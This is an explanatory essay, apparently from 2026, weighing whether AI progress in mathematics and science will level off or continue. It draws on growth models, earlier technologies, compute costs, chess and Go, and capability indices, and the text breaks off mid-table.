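# Will AI's Gains in Mathematics and Science Continue or Level Off?

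## What a one-off lift and lasting growth would each look like

In the summer of 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Little more than a year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics, in 372 groups, claiming full or partial answers to unsolved problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. These claims have been checked to different degrees. Dozens of people and several independent programs went over the Riemann proof within a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports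 that only about 42% of the main October results came with a proof that a computer can check. Three papers were soon withdrawn because of errors.

Mathematicians disagree about what follows. Ben Green of Oxford opened a meeting at the Royal Society in London by speaking of a possible golden age in which much that mathematicians value is nonetheless under threat, as Plus Maths reported in *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, told the French Mathematical Society that all his avenues of research were gone, according to Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026). Even if both are right about 2026, it is unclear what will be happening in 2030. Hundreds of claimed solutions within months may be the start of a faster pace of discovery or a one-time gain from a new tool. Forecasts have been a weak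 guide so far. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis around 2035, as Zvi noted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Levels, rates and ceilings

A one-off lift, which economists call a level effect, raises output or the stock of knowledge once but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Lasting growth, or a growth effect, means that knowledge grows at a permanently higher rate.

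A hypothetical example shows the difference between a one-off lift and lasting growth. In a field whose stock of knowledge grows by 2% a year, a tool that adds 20% at once puts the field about nine years ahead of where it would have been, and it stays that far ahead. A tool that raises the growth rate from 2% to 3% adds much less at first, but it overtakes the one-off lift after about nineteen years, and the gap keeps widening. The one-off lift looks far more impressive in the early years, so an observer cannot tell from a burst of results alone which of the two is under way.

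A measure saturates when it flattens out near a ceiling. That ceiling may be a limit of the technology, of the supply of problems, or only of the test. OpenAI says it moved to larger evaluations on open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* in The Free Press Journal. Because no score can pass 100%, a score that levels off near the top of a test is no evidence that the model has stopped improving.

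Growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens at a ceiling traces an S-curve. Its usual formula is the logistic function:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* the speed of growth and *t*₀ the midpoint, where growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to plain exponential growth, *L*·e^{*k*(*t* − *t*₀)}. Early data therefore give a good estimate of *k* but almost no information about *L*, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*k* leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. A ceiling estimated from the first year of a boom mostly reflects the assumptions of the person fitting the curve.

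### A backlog of 1,000 problems

Suppose that mathematicians have a backlog of 1,000 unsolved problems and pose 20 new ones a year. A new system has a reach of 40%, meaning that it can solve 40% of such problems at a cost somebody will pay. It solves 400 in its first year. In its second year, it faces the 600 problems it could not solve and 20 new ones, and it solves 8 of the new ones. It solves another 8 each year after that. Yearly output has dropped by 98%, although the system is as capable as it was in the first year.

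Now let the reach also rise by 10 percentage points a year. Each rise opens up old problems that the system could not do before. In the second year it solves 100 of those and half of the 20 new ones, 110 in all. In general,

$$\text{solved in a year} = r\,n + \Delta r\,B$$

where *r* is the reach, *n* the number of new problems, Δ*r* the year's gain in reach and *B* the number of problems posed before that year, solved or unsolved.

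| Year | Solved, reach fixed at 40% | Solved, reach rising 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 110 |
| 3 | 8 | 114 |
| 7 | 8 | 130 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 |

The most important row is the last, where the reach is 100% and the backlog is empty by the seventh year. From then on, the system can solve only newly posed problems. Steady improvement has made the lift last longer, but for output to stay high after that, the supply of problems has to grow too. With the reach fixed at 40%, each solved problem would have to lead to two and a half new ones of the same average difficulty to hold output at 400 a year.

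It is doubtful that solved problems lead to new ones at anything like that rate. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes good conjectures as a limited resource that has regenerated slowly, because mathematicians came up with new ones while struggling with the old. The example also assumes that new problems are no harder than old ones, which is too optimistic. In *Mathematicians*, Michael Freedman (2026) advises his fellow mathematicians to push AI systems until the systems get stuck and to spend their own effort on the hardest questions. If mathematicians follow that advice, the new problems will mostly be beyond the systems' reach.

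Nobody outside the laboratories can measure reach, the share of problems a model can solve, with any precision. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, which lowers the figure to about 6%. It also notes that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. The true figure for October could also be higher than 9%, because the company published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae adds that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, in which case the 4,000 are not a sample of the problems that mathematicians have left unsolved.

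In the summer, the newsletter Understanding AI gave a lower estimate, a guess that OpenAI's systems had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried. It also noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems on a public list kept by the research institute Epoch AI, mostly the less interesting ones. These figures are shares of different sets of problems, so they can't be used together to show a trend. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed on, which would help more than another batch of successes.

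### Which quantity levels off

In the backlog example, where the system's reach is fixed, the number of problems solved per year collapses while its ability stays the same. The growth of usable knowledge may change differently from both.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical uses for the October results. He expects uses to come if and when human mathematicians understand the ideas in the papers. If he is right, usable knowledge lags behind the count of solved problems and could keep growing for years after the count has flattened. The count could also climb while usable knowledge stood still. Live Science's opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* warns that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematics, and that a proof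 can be valid without showing why its conclusion holds. In *Math 2.0*, Terence Tao (2026) makes the general point that solving problems was always a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics, and a fairly accurate one only while proofs were scarce.

The word "unbounded" is also ambiguous. It can mean that gains have no ceiling at all, that they have no ceiling at human level, or that no ceiling will limit them for decades.

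Tao says there are infinitely many problems, with no upper limit on their difficulty. His claim does not extend to the abilities of AI systems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the axioms. No machine can therefore answer every question, but the proof does not rule out a machine that keeps improving.

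Some people openly defend the claim that human level is no ceiling. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, says he expects AI "very shortly" to be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do. By December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, thought that frontier systems had already passed humans at finding solutions to open problems. Neither statement rules out a ceiling somewhat above human level. As for the coming decades, Freedman is confident that the models will get stronger as the technology matures and thinks further jumps from new designs are quite likely, but he doesn't say over what period. For most practical purposes, the claim about decades is the one that matters, and it is also the hardest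 to support with a single year of results.

### How the systems find proofs

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including mathematical papers. A later stage, reinforcement learning, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This stage doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require a reliable way to check answers, and mathematics has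 unusually good ones. Tao attributes the field's exposure to AI to this ease of checking, the fact that proofs need no physical experiment, and the huge literature available in digital form.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes a step, calls a tool such as a calculator or a literature search, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours. Developers can run many agents on one problem at once and keep whatever passes the check. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. The real gain is smaller because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, and extra attempts don't help when a single attempt has no chance of success. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly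 millions of dollars of computing. By contrast, nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put that, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. The problems differ too much in difficulty for this to count as a measured fall in price. Still, any real fall in price would let people solve more problems on the same budget, even if the model had not improved.

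### What counts as a result

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe or suspect is true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from axioms, which are accepted starting points, to the statement. A counterexample is a single case that breaks a general claim. For example, *n* = 40 is a counterexample to the conjecture that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 up. The formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A clever search may be enough to find a counterexample, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 groups of results in October, or 21%, as counterexamples.

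A Lean formalisation is a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another's work is mostly not circular: the kernel applies fixed logical rules without statistical guessing, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

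The Riemann proof shows what a full check involves. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly that statement, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

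Lean gives no assurance about the prose that accompanies the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Formalising a proof is also a large job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A missing formalisation is therefore weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

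### Three answers

In the coming years, the gains could level off if the systems soon solve the problems within their reach, and neither that reach nor the supply of good problems grows fast enough to make up for it. They could continue if the models keep improving and each advance opens up further work. Or they could continue only where answers can be checked quickly, so that mathematics and programming advance rapidly while fields that depend on experiments or judgement move at about their old speed. One essay states the core of this third view in its title, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*.

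How large a concession the last answer is depends on how many kinds of work turn out to be checkable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI and whom Zvi quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything that can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. Defector puts the limit much sooner, at physics, where theories can be equally sound on paper and only an experiment can show which is right.

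## The case that the gains will level off, and the record of earlier technologies

People who expect AI's gains to level off usually start from the history of technology. A new tool lifts performance sharply while engineers apply it to the work it suits best. Then suitable work runs short, each further improvement costs more than the last, and the curve flattens. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

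1. Most technologies follow S-curves.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. The steep rise of 2025 and 2026 therefore tells us little about what comes next.

Taken strictly, this only removes a reason for expecting the rise to continue. It does not show when the curve will flatten or how high it will have climbed by then. Anyone who predicts a plateau soon needs evidence about AI itself, and some look for it in the progress charts. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that the charts usually offered as proof of exponential growth actually show logistic growth, and that improvement will therefore slow and then level off.

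*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the case in more detail. It reanalyses measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates an AI model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR had found that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's figures for 15 leading models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

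They think two S-curves lie behind the apparent exponential. One belongs to the basic language model, which improved as developers added text and computing power. The other belongs to reasoning, the long step-by-step work for which OpenAI began training its models with o1, first released in September 2024. In their model the two multiply:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

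Here *h* is the task length, *b* the basic ability, *r* the reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and the two γs are constants. Both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves, with fitted midpoints in November 2024 for *b* and June 2026 for *r*. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually slowing rate, until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then flattens. So growth can continue as long as researchers keep adding new components. They conclude that exponential progress now needs another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they don't claim to know whether one will come.

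### Reading a ceiling from early data

The trouble with dating a plateau this way lies in the logistic curve itself, which solves the equation

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

The bracket acts as a brake, which hardly slows growth while *y* is far below the ceiling *L*. For a curve that starts at 1, the logistic formula becomes

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-kt}}$$

Take two such curves with the same *k*, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

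| Pure exponential growth | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

By the time exponential growth would have produced a tenfold rise, the two curves differ by only 8%, although one has a ceiling ten times as high. Even that gap is hard to use as evidence of which curve AI is following. If the curve with the higher ceiling had a growth rate 3.4% lower, it would also be at 9.2, the lower curve's value, and nobody measures the growth rate of AI ability to within 3.4%.

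Real processes can be harder to predict than the logistic formula suggests. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements couldn't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

The survey *Forecasting* (2020) also warns that fitting programs err toward S-curves that flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in published forecasts, which tend to put the curve's midpoint close to the present. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak.

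Ge and colleagues' midpoint fits this pattern suspiciously well, since it falls five months before the release of the newest model in their data. Their S-curve has a much smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but they chose it to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths. Ge and colleagues say the two aren't directly comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts their fit first in a list of S-curves that people declared too early, because the next model released was above the predicted curve.

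Astral Codex Ten suggests a different default for anyone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives AI's trend a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of breaking within two. I would be wary of the precision, because a different starting date gives quite different figures.

If we count from the first reasoning model, released in September 2024, a break within two years is about as likely as not. Which of the two dates to use depends on whether AI is one long trend or a series of methods, each taking over from the last. The same question applies to older technologies.

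### Four earlier technologies

Airliner speed is the favourite example of levelling off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1935 flew at 346 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 897 km/h, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Commercial Aircrafts*. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, flies at 902 km/h. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* reports that speeds have fallen, from 525 knots for the 707 to between 480 and 510 knots today.

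This limit is mostly due to fuel. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed (Slate), so flying 10% faster means about 21% more drag. Close to the speed of sound, drag rises much more steeply because shock waves form on the wing. Boeing designed an airliner to fly at 98% of the speed of sound but cancelled it in 2002 (New England Skeptical Society, 2017).

A successor technology did make airliners twice as fast, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Concorde cruised at about 2,180 km/h and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but its makers built only 20, and it was never economically viable, according to MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* also blames the American ban on supersonic flight over land, though Boom has an interest in saying so because it wants to sell supersonic airliners.

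With steam engines the limit was physical. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned roughly half a percent of the heat in its coal into useful work. James Watt's engines, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel, reached about 3% in the late eighteenth century, and the best Cornish pumping engines managed around 10% by the 1840s. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot had worked out the most that any heat engine can achieve:

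$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the maximum efficiency is 19%, and no refinement of a low-pressure engine could have exceeded it. Engineers passed that limit by building boilers and turbines that could withstand higher temperatures. At 600°C the maximum is 65%, and the best coal-fired steam plants now reach about 45%. Plants that put a gas turbine in front of the steam turbine exceed 60%. Efficiency has risen by a factor of more than 100 over three centuries, but it cannot double again because no engine can exceed 100%.

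Engineers could use Carnot's formula to calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine and to see which quantity would raise it. AI researchers have no comparable formula for the best mathematical reasoning a given design could produce, so they have to guess from trends how much improvement is still possible.

Transistor density, the number of switches on a given area of chip, rose for half a century because engineers kept replacing their methods. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 190 transistors per square millimetre. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 had more than 130 million per square millimetre, an average of one doubling every two and a half years.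 Manufacturers printed the circuits with ever shorter wavelengths of light, going from 436 nanometres to 13.5. When flat transistors began to leak too much current, they raised the channel into a vertical fin. Each step took much more research than the one before.

The clock speed of those same chips rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004, to 3.8 billion cycles a second, but has not quite doubled since, because faster switching produces more heat than a chip can shed. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, so someone who had tracked only clock speed would have wrongly concluded in 2010 that computing had levelled off.

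DNA sequencing got cheaper by a factor of 1.84 a year on average between 2001 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI study summarised in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The fall was much faster from late 2007 to late 2011 than before or after. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $8,000 in late 2011 and $500 in 2022. The cost therefore fell about 1.5-fold a year in the first period, more than fivefold a year in the second and 1.3-fold a year in the third. The older machines read DNA fragments in at most a few hundred thin tubes at a time. Around 2008, the big sequencing centres adopted machines that read millions of fragments in parallel. Once laboratories had switched, chemicals and instruments made up most of the remaining cost, and these got cheaper only gradually.

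Sequencing is therefore the closest precedent for a burst of progress followed by a much slower advance. Even in the slower period, the price fell by another factor of 16 in about eleven years.

In all four cases, the gains from a particular method leveled off. Whether the whole field leveled off depended on the next method and whether anyone could afford it. Four famous technologies are too few to show how often a successor arrives, but they do show that "most technologies follow S-curves" is a safer claim about a single method, such as jet engines or one way of printing circuits, than about a whole field, such as transport or computing. AI is more like a field, since the name has covered training on text, reinforcement learning and agents within a few years. The earlier cases support the view that today's methods will run into limits, but they don't show whether the next ones will be ready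 by then.

### Gordon's one big wave

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that even a long series of inventions can use up the most important improvements. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes the century from 1870 to 1970 as a single wave, in which electric light, running water, the car, the telephone and modern medicine changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the work of carrying water by hand, and that gain can't be repeated. Gordon also points to travel, which sped up from the horse to the jet and then stopped getting faster.

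Gordon's evidence is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In the United States, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Its growth recovered to 1.0% between 1994 and 2004, when firms adopted the internet, and fell back to 0.4% in the following decade. Gordon argues that computers gave the economy a one-off lift that lasted about ten years.

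Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, answers that Gordon leaves out the effect of technology on science. He argues that better instruments, such as microscopes, X-ray methods and computers, let scientists see things they couldn't before, and that their discoveries lead to inventions nobody could have listed in advance. AI would be an obvious addition to these instruments.

Other economists say that Gordon judged digital technology too soon. The historian Paul David showed that American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around small motors. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that the gains from digital technology are similarly delayed. A less successful objection is that official statistics miss the value of free online services. Chad Syverson calculated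 in 2017 that this unmeasured value would have to be implausibly large to account for the productivity slowdown.

Gordon is persuasive about the inventions he describes, but his argument is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that people's unmet wants matter less than those already satisfied, or are harder to meet. In mathematics, his point applies directly to the famous conjectures, since each can be proved for the first time only once. It applies less to theory building, where a new concept can create new questions.

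### What would limit AI

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has examined whether the cost of computing will limit AI's progress. Developers can use more computing power for training on text, for reinforcement learning, or for inference, which means running the finished model. For instance, they can let the model reason longer about each question. Ord thinks reinforcement learning and inference drove most of the recent progress and that both are becoming expensive.

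His case about reinforcement learning rests largely on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises it, 100 times more inference raised the model's score on a school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

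Developers could accept such poor returns because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as training on text, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by five and a half. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated that roughly one tenfold increase remained before the two costs were equal, and that developers could perhaps afford one more after that.

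Inference costs recur with every use of a model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read prices off a METR chart of software tasks. On 45-minute tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work it replaced. On two-hour tasks it cost about $120, the hourly cost of a human engineer. On the longest tasks it could manage, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He adds that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true figures may be several times lower.

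From this he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so the strong results of 2026 don't contradict him. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills whose results a program can check. If he is right, mathematics should be among the last fields to slow down.

Epoch AI, a research institute, replied the same month that these costs don't last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability was falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to score 27% on Epoch's FrontierMath test. By December a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch also considered the evidence on reinforcement learning too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and in another study, at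 much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Later figures strengthened the point about prices. An Epoch study of September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% after two years. The study measured performance on benchmarks, and developers may train their models for those benchmarks. Even if the true rate is half as fast, a proof that costs $1 million today would cost a few thousand dollars within about four years.

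Cheaper inference makes existing abilities more widely available, but it doesn't by itself let the best model solve a problem that no model could solve before. On this point, Ord's argument holds despite Epoch's reply. Hindustan Times cites another Epoch estimate, that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring annual spending to about $10 trillion, a third of what the American economy produces in a year, so spending growth has to slow well before then.

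How much progress would slow if spending stopped growing depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power about threefold a year and better hardware 1.4-fold, or 4.2-fold together. With spending also growing fourfold, effective computing power grows almost 17-fold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of that power, as the charts suggest, holding spending flat would cut the pace of improvement by about half. The slowdown would be larger if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, and smaller if AI systems take over much of the search.

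## The case that the gains will continue

People can expect AI to keep improving for a long time even if they accept that every method eventually levels off. Their view rests on three premises: human ability is not a limit for machines, the supply of researchers no longer depends on how many people universities can train, and developers have found a new way to improve AI whenever an earlier one slowed. All three describe things that have already begun to happen, but the forecast requires them to hold well beyond what anyone has observed.

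### Chess and Go after the human champions

Chess has the longest history since a machine overtook people. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The gap *d* between two players predicts the stronger one's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

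A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%. Deep Blue's 58% corresponds to a lead of roughly 60 points, although six games are too few to estimate the lead precisely.

Human players' strength has hardly changed since then. ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus* gives the top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2840 in 2026, down from his peak of 2882 in 2014. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, rated the free program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May list for fast games. CCRL's ratings come only from games between programs, so the gap of about 950 points is a rough guide. Taken at face value, it implies that Carlsen would draw one game in every 120 against Stockfish and lose the rest.

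Chess programs are also still getting stronger. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 36 Elo points for version 15 over version 14 (2021), then 46 to 50 points for each of the next three versions. In their 2026 announcement of version 19, they reported up to 44 more. The total is about 220 points in five years, enough for version 19 to score 78% against version 14. The gap would be smaller in ordinary games, because the developers start their tests from lopsided openings to avoid too many draws.

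Those draws are a sign that chess does have a ceiling. No program can do better than perfect play, and most experts believe a perfectly played game is a draw. Human champions turned out to be far below that ceiling.

The gap opened faster in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind rated that version 3,739 on its own scale, its successor of early 2017 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero, which it presented that October, 5,185. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. Superhuman programs still had weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find blind spots in KataGo, a strong later Go program, and an American amateur who studied the trick it found won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

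Critics object that chess and Go have fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and a result that a program can score. A Go program can therefore play millions of games against itself, always facing an opponent of its own strength, and learn something from each. Mathematics is similar in part, since Lean can check a finished proof just as reliably. But an attempt at a hard problem usually produces no proof and little to learn from, and no program can score whether a theorem was worth proving. Today's general systems may also learn less well than the game programs did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test built around a complex board game.

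Since November there has been evidence from mathematics itself: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had tried to prove for 167 years. Alpöge wrote in the note announcing his proof that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that he was publishing before he had mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. He and Claude worked together, so the proof doesn't show what the model could have done alone, but it does show that AI's ability to find proofs can exceed that of humans, at least for some very hard theorems. The first premise is still an extrapolation for choosing questions and building theories, where nothing like Lean exists.

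### Researchers made of chips

The economist Noah Smith set out the second premise in October 2026 in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Until this year, he writes, science depended on trained human researchers. A country could train more scientists, but the ablest people were mostly in research already, so each expansion lowered average ability. He cites a 2024 estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this had reduced the average ability of US researchers by 37% to 53%. Low birth rates were making the shortage worse. If AI agents can do research autonomously, this limit disappears, because anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more agents.

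AI also avoids the long training that human scientists need. A human scientist takes decades to reach the frontier of a field, a delay that economists call the burden of knowledge, and may be past their most original years by then. An AI system can read the literature quickly and switch subjects easily. Smith also expects AI to shorten the wait between an experiment and a theory that explains it by a factor of ten or more. For comparison, Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the light that hot bodies give off, and James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data.

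A huge number of agents can work on many problems at once. Smith's example is OpenAI's research on neurodegenerative disease, in which thousands of agents each took one disrupted gene from an atlas of the mouse brain, studied how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people working through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year. Laboratories still have to test the resulting leads. Smith leaves open whether so many agents could solve any single problem much faster than a few could.

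OpenAI's attempts at all 4,000 problems in its October mathematics work cost $4 million, assuming that each attempt cost $1,000, the top of the range that Leech and colleagues estimated, and that failed attempts cost no more than successful ones. The same money would employ 25 researchers for a year at $160,000 each, but each would have 160 problems to work on, far more than anyone can study seriously in that time.

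Smith concedes that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns, although he expects the next few decades to be extraordinary for science if civilisation survives them. He also concedes that some essential step may go on needing people, most likely long-range conceptual thinking, where AI seems to be improving more slowly. He would bet against that need lasting much longer but admits that it might. Even then, he says, each scientist would have far more machinery to direct than before.

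Smith's argument also has to explain why growth would last. Going from ten thousand researchers to a million artificial ones would give only a one-time boost unless their number or ability kept rising. Smith answers that discoveries make the economy richer, and the extra income pays for more computing, which leads to more discoveries. Whether this loop is strong enough depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much AI can improve itself.

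AI companies have shown so far that they can make as many attempts at well-posed problems as they can pay for. That is already a large change, but it is less than a supply of researchers, who also decide what to attempt. Smith's statement about autonomous researchers is itself conditional.

### One method after another

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single number for each model. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

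$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the test that the model gets right, and α measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with a test in place of the opponent. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can place them all on one scale, even those with no test in common. It fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

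The scores below come from a table by Epoch AI that covers models released up to the summer of 2026.

| Model | Released | Index | Trained for long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | no |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | yes |
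| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | yes |

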